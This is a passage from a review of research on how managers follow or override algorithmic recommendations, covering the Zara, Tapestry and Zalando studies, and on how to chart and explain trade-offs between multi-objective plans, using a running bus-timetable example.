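The estimate may be too low because own-store managers saw the new display too. If it made them more willing to follow the system, the subtraction removes part of the effect. The estimate could also be too high, since the franchises started about 15 points behind and might have caught up anyway. The timing is some evidence against this, because the averages did not move after the first change and the franchises' adherence rose sharply after the second. The study also does not show that the reference value would have worked if managers had not already seen Y for a year.

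The effect was also uneven. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had adhered least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had adhered most. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since people selected for unusually low or high figures tend to score closer to the average next time, even without any intervention. That could explain why the gap between the two groups narrowed, but it would not raise the overall average.

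Zara wanted higher adherence to the system to earn more, but average adherence remained below 70%. Y was generally higher in the winter 2013 sale than in 2010, but many other things could have changed it over those three years. The 2008 pilot is still the best evidence that following the system raised earnings.

### When staff can follow the calculation

Zara's managers saw a recommended price and a revenue forecast, but the changes to the screen did not show them how the system had calculated either. In a field experiment at a large fashion company, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that staff followed a model less readily when they could work through its reasoning (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*).

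Sara Brown's MIT Sloan School of Management article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could see how the rule worked but could not follow the model. Recommendations from both sometimes conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

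When allocators felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the model they could not follow, and performed better with it. Overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue when the two models were about equally good.

DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. From these they developed the idea of *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand the process behind it better than they do. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the rule gives those weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The forecast is 15.6 bags. An allocator can see that the last week accounts for most of the forecast, decide that a single wealthy tourist must have been responsible, and send 11. Interviewees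 often made up such stories to connect a model's inputs with its output. This is much harder with a model that finds patterns in 16 weeks of data.

A second reason suggested by the interviews was that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. People who are unsure what to do often take guidance from others with the same experience, and the researchers call using this tendency "social proofing the algorithm". They attribute the result to the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model whose workings nobody could scrutinise.

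The experiment cannot show how much each contributed, because the models differed in both respects. They also used different information. An allocator who knew that a promotion had inflated last week's sales had a good reason to correct the simple rule, but less reason to correct a model that already allowed for promotions. DeStefano and colleagues partly answer this objection by describing the two models as similar in performance. However, models with the same average accuracy can fail in different weeks, and the simple rule's failures around holidays would have been easy to spot. If allocators noticed those failures and then corrected the rule too often, the cause would be closer to an ordinary loss of confidence after an error than to transparency.

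The effect of an explanation is easier to isolate when the model stays the same. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment on bicycle rentals, charts of how the model worked made no clear difference to how many people used it. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment at a European country's public employment agency, where counsellors used a model to assess the risks facing newly registered jobseekers. Every counsellor saw the model's assessment, and one group also saw how much each piece of information had contributed to it. The researchers argue that such explanations can make people more confident in some options just because they match what people already believe. At Tapestry, seeing the calculation instead led allocators to reject advice, but in both cases people judged a recommendation by whether its reasons agreed with their own.

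A company would therefore be unwise to hide a model's workings in the hope that staff will follow it. Involving colleagues looks more promising. The figures from Zara are consistent with this, since own-store managers, who had helped to improve the screen, followed the system more than franchise managers did. But own-store managers also had to use the tool and worked alongside one another at headquarters, which might explain the difference instead.

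### Which overrides pay?

The most direct way to find out what managers' overrides are worth is to block some of them at random. Zara and Tapestry did not do this, but the online fashion retailer Zalando did, in two experiments described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

Zalando's software sets prices unless somebody intervenes. Each week it forecasts how many of each product customers in each country will buy at 15 levels of discount. A solver then chooses the discounts that should yield the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The company thus has two aims, but treats revenue as a constraint. Further limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, protect against bad forecasts.

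Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a larger discount. They may know about a trend that has not reached the sales data. But an average category has about 39,000 products, and managers always propose the same discount for every country, although demand differs by country. In interviews, some managers said they distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked, the reverse of the pattern at Tapestry. Managers' overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

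Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the proposed overrides by using the company's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. To limit the financial risk, the first experiment covered only the lowest-ranked half of the overrides. It involved about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries, regardless of ranking, and lasted 13 days. In both, the company grouped products that customers might buy in place of one another. It blocked every override in randomly chosen groups and let managers price the others as usual. The managers who proposed the discounts did not know about the first experiment while it was running.

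The table shows what happened to products with an override when the company blocked it.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half by forecast | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment, worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
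| Second experiment, better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

In the second experiment, blocking the better half of overrides reduced profit by about a third. Blocking all of them had no clear effect, because the good and bad overrides partly cancelled out. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should let managers intervene but block the overrides it forecasts will do badly.

The evidence against the worse half of overrides is weaker than the first experiment suggests. Blocking them raised profit by 237% in that experiment but by only 11% in the second, where the true effect could plausibly be between a 9% loss and a 30% gain. The percentages exaggerate the difference. Some products in the first experiment were losing money with the overrides in place, so the 237% is probably relative to a small profit. The experiments also took place in different sets of countries. Still, a small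 sample can't explain all of the difference, because the second result is too precise.

Revenue and profit moved in opposite directions in the first experiment, which is the closest these studies come to a multi-criteria decision. Someone responsible for profit would want to block those overrides, but someone responsible for revenue or for clearing stock might want to keep them, since the company sold 65% fewer units without them. Category managers told the researchers that they sometimes propose discounts to correct overstocking, and two weeks is too short to show what the unsold stock would eventually cost.

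The forecast could identify good overrides in advance, even though the software had not chosen those prices itself. Huelden and colleagues believe that safety limits often prevented it from doing so. When a manager proposed a steep discount, it broke a limit that the algorithm had to respect, but the forecast predicted that the discount would be worthwhile. If so, some of the managers' value lay in approving prices that the software could calculate but could not set alone. The experiments do not show how much of their value came from this and how much from their knowledge of fashion.

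### Using knowledge that the model lacks

Managers often justify an override by saying that they have information the model lacks. Even if they do, they may use it badly. Huelden and colleagues cite a 2023 study of hotel prices by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in which managers had private information, or thought they had, but did not necessarily set better prices than the algorithm recommended.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose an explanation in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to use much the same weights every time:

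final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

The mistake is to keep w constant, which gives the manager's view too much influence on some days and too little on others. Suppose an algorithm predicts 1,000 passengers on a bus route and the manager always averages its prediction with their own, so w = 0.5. On an ordinary day, the manager has a hunch that 1,200 people will travel, which makes the average 1,100. The manager has no information that the algorithm lacks, so 1,000 would have been the better figure. On another day, the manager knows that a festival will bring 400 extra passengers. The algorithm has no data on the festival. The manager predicts 1,400, but the average is 1,200, which leaves 200 people at the stop.

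The researchers tested this in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to average in this way, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%, even when they could not see how it worked. A bus manager who knows that the model includes school holidays but not festivals can tell that only festivals need a correction. These participants learned only what went into the algorithm, whereas Tapestry's allocators could see how the simple rule turned past sales into a forecast.

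A third experiment steered people away from averaging altogether. They were to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information. This reduced errors by 34%. In the bus example, the manager would add nothing on the ordinary day and 400 on the day of the festival.

An earlier study, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021), supports the same approach. It compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much to adjust for what they alone know. To give a complete forecast, people must also process the ordinary data, which the algorithm does more consistently, and their random errors enter the result. The study proved that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make such errors, and that the advantage disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters. Experiments with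 students and online workers supported this.

The information people have may also overlap with the information the model uses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the benefit of a recommendation depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has. If the model has already used the weather report, a manager who raises its forecast because the weather will be fine is counting the same fact twice.

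All of these studies concern predictions of a single number. With a timetable, the nearest equivalent of adding 400 is to add the missing fact to the model, for example as a constraint that the festival route must have six buses an hour, and solve it again. This keeps the manager's knowledge separate from their general opinion of the plan, and the same separation reduced errors in the experiments.

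### When is low adherence a fault?

An override is probably a mistake if the manager wants what the model maximises, the model has proved better at achieving it, and the manager has no relevant information that the model lacks. Many overrides at Zara seem to fit this description. The managers' pay depended on revenue, which the pilot had increased, although in only two countries. The records don't show whether a particular manager knew something about a particular price, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that managers sometimes know about trends or special days that the system misses. Managers should therefore probably have accepted more than 46.4% of the recommendations, but not all of them.

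The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether the remaining overrides are mistakes. Zalando's managers left about 93% of the model's prices unchanged, a higher share than at Zara, yet blocking the better half of their overrides still reduced profit. The size of an override is no better a guide. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which only small departures from a system helped, and another in which only large ones did.

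When a model has several objectives, its recommendation depends on weights that somebody else may have chosen, so the manager may not want what it maximises. Suppose the model recommends Plan B and the council adopts Plan C, which costs more but has a shorter wait and lower emissions. The model cannot show that this choice is wrong. If the council instead adopts Plan E, which C dominates, it either has overlooked C or has a reason that the objectives leave out, such as the direct bus to the hospital. Software could flag such a choice without assuming any weights, and the council's response would show which explanation was correct.

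A retailer with thousands of products can measure the effect of overrides by blocking some at random, but a town that redesigns its bus network once a decade makes too few decisions for that, so it has to ask people for their reasons. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several cases at companies, including one in hydropower, in which developers improved a model after finding out why its users had departed from it.

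## How can the trade-offs between many plans be drawn?

Charts can help a council notice that one bus plan beats another on every objective. They also show the alternatives that a recommendation alone leaves out. Miettinen (2014), in *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems*, asks that a chart be easy to understand, lose little information and add none by accident. Most charts come close to meeting these criteria with five plans and three objectives, but all of them fall short on at least one criterion with hundreds of plans and ten objectives.

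### Tables and heat maps

The simplest display is a table with a row for each plan and a column for each objective. It gives exact values and nothing overlaps, but comparing long columns of numbers is slow, so designers often put a bar in each cell, with its length showing the value.

A heat map uses colour instead. In this one, the bus plans are ordered by cost, and a darker cell means a worse value.

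| Plan | Cost | Mean wait | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ░░ | ██ | ██ |
| B | ░░ | ▒▒ | ██ |
| C | ▒▒ | ░░ | ░░ |
| E | ▓▓ | ▒▒ | ▒▒ |
| D | ██ | ░░ | ░░ |

The cost column darkens from top to bottom while the other two mostly lighten, which shows the trade-off. E is the exception, with a row darker than C's in every column because C dominates it. How easily readers see either pattern depends on the order of the rows. Walker (2018), in *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation*, notes that rearranging rows and columns can bring out a trade-off, but that dominance is hard to see in a heat map. If 200 rows separated C from E, few readers would notice that C dominates E. Shading also hides small differences. With only four shades, A's emissions of 9 kilotonnes look the same as B's 8.

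### Scatterplots

A scatterplot shows one objective on each axis and each plan as a point. With cost on the horizontal axis and waiting time on the vertical axis, A is at the top left, D is at the bottom right, and better plans are closer to the bottom left corner. C is below and to the left of E, so it is better on both objectives.

The slope between two points shows how many minutes each extra £1m saves. The points fall steeply from A to B, where £2m buys a cut of six minutes, and gently from C to D, where £5m buys a cut of only three. The bend between B and C shows a council where further cuts become expensive.

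A plot of waiting time against CO₂ instead makes D look like the obvious choice, because D has the lowest value on both axes. The plot doesn't show that D costs the most. *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025), a paper on making silicon crystals, warns that a plan on the front for one pair of objectives may do badly on another pair.

A scatterplot matrix avoids this by plotting every pair of objectives. For k objectives, there are k(k − 1)/2 different scatterplots, which is 3 for three objectives, 10 for five and 45 for ten. Many matrices also repeat each plot with its axes swapped. Miettinen explains that the repetition lets readers follow one objective along a single row or column.

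Even a full matrix can miss a conflict that involves three objectives at once. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin, 2025) gives an example with 19 undominated plans, none of which scores above 50 on all three objectives. Neither the scatterplots nor the correlations between pairs reveal this. A town would face the same conflict if its plans could be any two of cheap, quick and clean, but never all three. The researchers propose a grid that splits each objective's range at a threshold and has a region for every combination of good and bad values. An empty region marks a combination that no plan offers.

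They also show patterns that a correlation can hide. Two objectives may conflict over half their range and improve together over the other half, but a single correlation for the whole range would make them look unrelated.

### Parallel coordinates

A parallel coordinates plot has one vertical axis per objective, placed side by side, and draws each plan as a line that meets every axis at the plan's value. If low values are at the bottom, plan A's line starts at the bottom of the cost axis and rises to the top of the other two. Plan D's line starts at the top of the cost axis and falls to the bottom of the others.

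Two lines cross between neighbouring axes when the plan that is better on one objective is worse on the other. Li, Zhen and Yao (2017), in *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates*, therefore treat the number of crossings as a measure of conflict between the two objectives. Among plans A to D, all six pairs of lines cross between cost and waiting time, so a shorter wait always costs more. None cross between waiting time and CO₂, so those two objectives improve together.

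The position of a crossing also shows the exchange rate between two objectives. Li and colleagues show that two plans' lines cross at a distance of 1/(1 − m) from the first axis, where the gap between the axes is 1 and m is the slope of the line joining the plans in a scatterplot. If every axis runs from the best value among plans A to D to the worst, moving from A to B raises cost by 0.2 of its axis and lowers waiting time by 0.5. The slope is therefore −2.5, and the lines cross 0.29 of the way from the cost axis to the waiting axis. For C and D, m is −0.5 and the lines cross 0.67 of the way along. The closer the crossing is to the cost axis, the less cost is added for a given cut in waiting time. The crossings give the same exchange rates as the scatterplot, but a newcomer is unlikely to find them without help.

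Dominance is easier to see. C dominates E, so E's line stays above C's on all three axes. Miettinen suggests that readers can spot a dominated plan because its line crosses none of the others, but this test is too strict because it would miss E, whose line crosses D's. A plan is dominated if any single line stays on the better side of its own all the way across.

### Axis order, direction and scale

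Each axis has at most two neighbours, so a parallel coordinates plot places only k − 1 pairs of objectives side by side.

| Objectives | Pairs in total | Pairs side by side in one plot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |

With ten objectives, a reader would need at least five orders to see every pair side by side. The order also affects how much the objectives seem to conflict. If the town's analyst puts cost in the middle, lines cross in both gaps, and a councillor may conclude that all three objectives conflict. With cost at one end, the councillor can see that shorter waits and lower emissions go together. Li and colleagues give an example with five objectives in which the conflict looks weak in one order and intense in another.

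Crossing lines indicate a conflict between two goals only if both axes have their good ends on the same side. If the town replaces "CO₂ emitted" with "CO₂ saved", the cleanest plans move from the bottom of that axis to the top. All the lines between waiting time and CO₂ now cross, although the plans are the same. Turning the axis upside down restores the original pattern but puts the larger numbers at the bottom.

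Scale matters because analysts usually stretch each axis to fit the values plotted on it. If D is removed, B's point on the cost axis moves from a fifth of the way up to two fifths, even though B costs the same. Stretching can also magnify a trivial difference. If every plan emitted between 4.0 and 4.1 kilotonnes, the lines would still spread over the whole CO₂ axis. Miettinen recommends stretched axes when the ranges differ widely, but would still show the numbers in their original units. Her system, WWW-NIMBUS, offers both absolute and relative scales.

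### Radar charts

A radar chart arranges the axes as spokes around a centre and joins each plan's values into a polygon. In *Visual Analysis for Multi-Attribute Choice*, a doctoral thesis on tools for choosing between options, Cibulski (2024) considers radar charts better for comparing a few plans than for showing how objectives relate.

Its weakness is that readers may judge a plan by the area of its polygon. With three spokes, the area is 0.433 × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₁), where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the distances from the centre. The designer can put the best values at the centre, so that a small polygon is good, or at the rim, so that a large one is good. This choice changes which bus plan appears to win, although Miettinen calls it mainly a matter of taste.

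| Plan | Area, best values at centre | Area, best values at rim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 0.43 |
| Apparent winner | D (smallest) | C (largest) |

The area formula multiplies neighbouring values. When the best values are at the centre, a plan that is terrible on one objective and perfect on the others therefore becomes a spike with no area, which makes the most expensive plan look flawless.

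With four or more objectives, the order of the spokes also matters. If the best values are at the centre, a plan that is worst on two of four objectives and best on the other two has an area of 0.5 when the two bad spokes are neighbours and zero when they are opposite. Miettinen describes an alternative, the petal diagram, which gives each objective its own wedge of the circle, so the order does not affect the total area.

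### Clutter and ambiguity

Walker shows 50 plans in a parallel coordinates plot and describes them as mostly indistinguishable. Much of this overlap is unavoidable on a Pareto front. If two undominated plans have different values, each must be better than the other on some objective, so their lines must cross or meet if every axis has its better values at the same end. With n such plans, there are at least n(n − 1)/2 crossings or meetings, or 1,225 for 50 plans.

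Analysts often respond by highlighting a few lines, such as the best plan for each objective. Osika and colleagues point out that these extreme plans may not be the most suitable. In the bus example, the extreme plans are A and D, and a council looking for a compromise would not want either of them.

Lines that meet on an axis cause a different problem. Plans B and E both have a mean wait of 14 minutes. If the plot shows only these two, in the same colour, lines from £12m and £16m on the cost axis meet at 14 minutes, then separate to 6 and 8 kilotonnes. A reader cannot tell which of those two values belongs to the £12m plan. If it were 6, that plan would dominate the other, but B is cheaper and E is cleaner, so neither dominates. Li and colleagues construct a similar example, in which two different sets of plans produce identical plots. Giving each plan its own colour solves the problem when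 there are two plans, but not when there are two hundred.

### Many objectives on a flat map

Another way to reduce clutter is to draw each plan as a single point on a map, with similar plans close together. A *self-organising map* begins as a grid of cells, each holding a value for every objective. The program takes a plan, finds the cell that resembles it most, and moves the values in that cell and its neighbours towards the plan's. After many repetitions, neighbouring cells represent similar plans. The analyst can then colour the grid by cost, waiting time and emissions in turn to see which regions do well on each objective.

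*RadViz* is a radial layout that places one anchor per objective around a circle. Each anchor pulls on a plan like a spring, with a force that depends on the plan's value for that objective, and the plan settles where the forces balance. With the rescaled bus values, plan D sits on the cost anchor because cost is the only objective on which it is not the best. Plan A sits halfway between the other two anchors.

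The balance point depends only on the proportions between a plan's values, so it can completely hide the fact that one plan dominates another. A plan with rescaled values of 0.2 on every objective is at the centre of the circle. So is a plan with 0.8 on every objective, although it is far worse on all of them.

Osika and colleagues explain that other methods usually bend the original space to flatten it, so they cannot preserve its exact geometry. Walker finds dominance even harder to see on self-organising maps than on heat maps. Some projections also depend on which plans are in the set, and Miettinen warns that adding or removing a plan can change the whole picture.

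Cibulski accepts that flat maps are good for finding groups of similar plans. She mostly excludes them from tools for choosing a plan, because people weighing a trade-off need the actual values and cannot read them from the distances between plans on the map.

### Filtering, linking and reweighting

Software can make a crowded chart readable by letting people change what it displays. The simplest method is to filter the plans by a limit. If a councillor sets a maximum wait of 12 minutes, only C and D remain. A maximum cost of £14m leaves A and B. Setting both limits leaves no plans, so the councillor can see that the two wishes are incompatible.

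A filter removes plans that narrowly miss a limit along with those that miss it by a wide margin. It would remove Plan F, a compromise at £14m and 13 minutes, for missing the limit by one minute. An engineer who tried Cibulski's software suggested that a fuzzy selection might represent vague preferences better than a sharp limit.

Linked views let a user select a plan in one chart and see it highlighted in all the others. Someone who likes plan D in the plot of waiting time against CO₂ could click on it and find it at the expensive end of both cost plots. Linking therefore helps readers follow one plan from panel to panel, which is the main difficulty with a scatterplot matrix.

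Users may also be able to change the weights and see how the ranking changes. This lets them adjust the formulation of the problem as well as examine the list of plans.

### ValueCharts and LineUp

Cibulski describes *ValueCharts* (2004) as a table whose column widths show the weights of the objectives. Widening a column raises that objective's weight. Each plan also has a stacked bar for its total score, with one segment per objective. A longer bar is better, so in the bus example a plan's score is 1 minus its weighted sum.

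With weights of 0.6 for cost, 0.3 for waiting time and 0.1 for CO₂, Plan B's stacked bar is 0.65 long, made up of 0.48 for cost, 0.15 for waiting time and 0.02 for CO₂. Plan A's bar is 0.60 long and consists entirely of cost. The segments show that most of B's winning score comes from its low cost, which the total alone would not show. Only the first segments start from a common line, so the others are hard to compare between plans.

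*LineUp* (2013) lets people combine objectives into a score more freely, and can show rankings with different weights side by side. Lines join each plan's position in one ranking to its position in the next. If the weight on cost rises to 0.7 and the weight on waiting time falls to 0.2, the bus plans move as follows.

| Rank | Weights 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | Weights 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
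| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | D | D |

A's line climbs from third place to first, crossing the lines of B and C, so a councillor can see how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

Both designs show the weights as well as the other plans, which most charts do not. But they depend on a weighted sum being the right way to combine objectives. No setting of the columns would put Plan F first, and the screen would not show why. Both designs also treat the passenger estimates behind the table as given.

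### PAVED

Cibulski designed *PAVED* with engineers in Linz who choose between simulated designs for electric motors and cannot put numbers on their preferences in advance. They already used scatterplots, so she first tried a scatterplot with small circular bar charts in place of points. The engineer advising her criticised it, so she switched to parallel coordinates, which he had shown interest in from the beginning.

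PAVED is intended for up to ten objectives and about a dozen design parameters (the model's decision variables). Users narrow down the plans with a *preference brush*, a filter with one end fixed at the good end of each axis. Users can move only the other end, so they cannot exclude the cheapest plans by accident. Three of the five engineers in the first evaluation found this confusing because they were used to adjusting selections from every side. After hearing the reason, one of them agreed that he could not think of a case where he would want to move the fixed end.

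Users can also colour the lines from green to red according to one objective and follow the colours across the other axes. If the town coloured its plans by cost, the greenest line would reach the bad end of both the waiting time and CO₂ axes. Users can click on a plan to mark it as a favourite, which keeps it visible even when a filter would exclude it. This would keep Plan F in view even though it missed the limit by a minute.

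PAVED does not turn any axes upside down, because Cibulski wanted to avoid distorting how people see the objectives. Instead, small triangles mark the good end of each axis. Lines that cross between two axes can therefore mean either conflict or agreement, depending on which way the two triangles point.

The engineers were not interested in having the software highlight the next-best plan. Cibulski suggests they knew the simulation could be inaccurate in ways an automatic search would overlook. But they valued being able to show customers how they had reached a decision. One engineer still preferred scatterplots for comparing two objectives, because they show how sharply the front bends.

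PAVED shows the available plans and, on request, the design parameters behind each one, but not the constraints or the calculations that produce the objective values. Its first users were professional engineers, some of whom already knew parallel coordinates, so a town council might find it harder to use.

### ParetoLens

Most charts of a Pareto front don't show whether the search missed something. *ParetoLens* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for specialists in evolutionary algorithms. The software draws two flat maps, one of the plans' decision variables and one of their objective values, and links both to a parallel coordinates plot and a table.

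ParetoLens uses grey shading behind its map of objective values to mark where the best possible plans are known to lie. Shaded areas without any points suggest that the search has missed part of the front. In one test problem, based on the design of a car's front structure, a widely used algorithm had found no plans in one of three shaded clusters. ParetoLens is one of the few designs that show the quality of the search in this way. But the shading requires a good approximation of the true front, which is often available for benchmark problems but usually not for real ones, where the best plans are what the solver is meant to find.

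The software also shows how flat maps can mislead. In another test problem, a shaded area appeared empty, but the parallel coordinates plot showed plans with almost the same values as those in the gap. The gap may therefore have come from the projection rather than the search. To help with such distortions, ParetoLens can draw a dashed line from a plan to its true nearest neighbour, wherever that neighbour appears on the map.

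Linking the two maps could help decision-makers find plans that have similar objective values but very different decision variables. For example, a town might have two very different timetables with nearly the same cost, waiting time and emissions, one of which might be much easier to introduce.

Ma and colleagues demonstrate the software through a fictional analyst and interviews with six specialists, two of whom had helped shape the design. They note that parallel coordinates become harder to read on an ordinary monitor when variables and objectives total more than about 30. They also acknowledge that the software treats plans as lists of numbers, with no picture of what each plan would mean in practice.

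### Drawing the ranking method

A ranking depends on the method that combines the weights with the objective values, as well as on the weights themselves. *VISTA*, by Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski, shows how to draw the method's effects. Each picture is a square in which every point is a hypothetical plan. The horizontal axis shows the plan's score on one criterion and the vertical axis shows its score on a second, with higher scores being better. The software uses a ranking method to compare each point with the plan in the middle, which scores 0.5 on both criteria. It colours the point green if the method ranks it above the middle plan, red if below, yellow if the two tie and blue if the method cannot compare them.

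Under a simple average, a lopsided plan that scores 0 on one criterion and 1 on the other ties with a middle plan that scores 0.5 on both. Two popular methods, SAW and TOPSIS, rank the lopsided plan lower, even with equal weights. Under these methods, a lopsided plan needs scores of about 0.2 and 1 to tie with the middle plan. Susmaga and colleagues call this a systematic bias towards balanced plans and trace it to the way the methods rescale the data.

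A common version of simple additive weighting (SAW) divides each plan's score on each criterion by the highest score among the plans compared. The middle plan then gets 0.5/0.5 = 1 on one criterion and 0.5/1 = 0.5 on the other, an average of 0.75. The lopsided plan gets 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. A council that chose equal weights to be neutral would therefore favour compromise without knowing it.

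A third method, VIKOR, produces a patchwork of colours. Susmaga and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict how VIKOR will treat a plan whose average is close to 0.5. This unpredictability would make the method difficult to defend in a council meeting.

VISTA shows a part of the formulation that is assumed even in ValueCharts and LineUp. However, its published pictures cover only two equally weighted criteria and one set of parameters for each of eight methods. They are more useful to an analyst choosing a method than to a council with three objectives and a particular list of plans.

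### Access to the assumptions

Someone who doubts the passenger forecast needs to change it and see what happens to the plans. Winder and Hiekata, in *User Interface Design for Multi-Objective Decision Making*, looked for software that would let non-technical people use multi-criteria optimisation models, but most interfaces seemed to be for the people who build the models. They drew up a list of interface features from six of their own projects, including ones on maritime shipping, campus design and property finance.

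Their proposed interface would let decision-makers set weights and thresholds, hide objectives, save earlier attempts and see a diagram of the system being modelled. It would also let them adjust the model's assumptions, including probabilities, and keep these clearly separate from the choices they control. In the bus example, the number of buses per hour is a choice and the number of passengers is an assumption. A councillor could lower the passenger forecast and check whether C still has the shorter wait.

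This is a specification, and Winder and Hiekata had not yet built or tested the complete interface. The developer also still defines the objectives and decides which assumptions users can change. The councillor could give waiting time more weight, but could not add access to the hospital as an objective.

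## How can a system explain why it proposes one plan and not another?

A chart of the bus plans can show a councillor that Plan C has a shorter wait and lower emissions than Plan B, but not why the model ranked B higher. Software can help explain the ranking by solving the problem again with the councillor's alternative, tracing the result back to the preferences the council stated, or finding simple rules that good plans follow. It can also let people question a language model connected to the solver.

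### Solving again with the user's alternative

People who ask why a system proposes a plan often have another plan in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the two. The software adds the user's alternative to the model as a constraint, solves the model again and reports what changes.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for cost, 0.3 for waiting time and 0.1 for CO₂, so the model recommends B. A councillor asks why the mean wait can't be 12 minutes or less. Only C and D meet that limit, and C has the better score. Compared with B, C would cut the wait by three minutes and emissions by three kilotonnes, but would cost £3m more. At these weights the reductions are worth about £2.25m, which is £0.75m less than the extra cost. The councillor learns that the shorter wait isn't free. If they would gladly pay £3m for both reductions, their disagreement is about the weights. If C had scored better than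 B, the solver's first search must have missed it, so changing a plan by hand and solving again can also test the solver.

Users do not always have an alternative plan in mind. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that finds alternatives for them. In its example, a robot crossing a building must balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective, the software looks for an undominated route that improves it by some minimum amount. It then draws the routes on a map and fills in a text template. It might report that another route is five minutes quicker but has 0.4 more expected collisions, and that the time saved is not worth the extra risk. If no route can improve an objective, the software reports that instead.

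If the minimum amount is tiny, the alternatives look almost the same as the original and show little about the trade-off. The software also improves one objective at a time, so the one to three alternatives it displays may not include the route a user would like best.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 106 online workers and kept the results of the 99 who gave valid answers to questions checking that they understood the task. Each participant received invented priorities, expressed in dollars (such as $1 per second of travel), and judged whether the robot's route was the best available for those priorities. It was in half of the scenarios, while in the others the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route on a map with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of the 99 also received explanations.

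The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). This does not mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The study's statistical estimates convert to the following probabilities for a typical person and question:

| | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Route matches the priorities | 68% | 89% |
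| Route does not match | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people did slightly worse than chance when the route was wrong for them. They were no less confident than when it was right, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 in both cases. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points. They also raised a combined score that rises with confidence in right answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones, which means much of the added confidence was deserved.

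It is less clear which part of the explanation helped. Participants who received an explanation saw figures for the alternative routes, and because every second and collision had a price, they could calculate which route was cheapest. A plain table of the alternatives might have helped as much as the sentence about why the robot rejected them. A council also has no agreed price for a minute's wait, so it could not check a recommendation by arithmetic alone.

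### Does an explanation inform people or persuade them?

An optimised plan often leaves somebody worse off than they hoped, and that person may want to know why. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, give the example of people who share a storage depot. When Alice asks why the solver left out her bed, the software forces it into the depot and solves again. Bob's bed, worth 4 units to him, has to come out to make room for hers, worth 2 units to her, so the total value falls by 2. A short explanation gives only this loss and a full one lists every change, and neither needs a chart.

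Forcing in one request can rearrange the whole plan, which makes the list of changes long. The software therefore maximises

α × quality of the new plan − β × number of changes.

A large α gives the best plan that grants the request, and a large β gives the one closest to the original. In tests on small problems, the two settings led to equally good plans and equally long explanations for 67 of 100 storage questions, but for only 9 of 100 questions about vehicle routes. Bus timetabling is probably more like vehicle routing, since moving one bus affects its later trips. The choice matters to the person asking because a large β can exaggerate how much the request worsens the plan, when a freer rearrangement might have granted it with a smaller loss.

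Zehtabi and colleagues showed 207 computer science students deliberately unfavourable solutions to problems of storage, sharing out tasks, seating wedding guests and routing vehicles. Students rated their satisfaction and their desire to complain from 1 to 5, before and after an explanation. For comparison, some received only the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The table gives the average desire to complain.

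| Problem | Before | After the apology | After the short explanation | After the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
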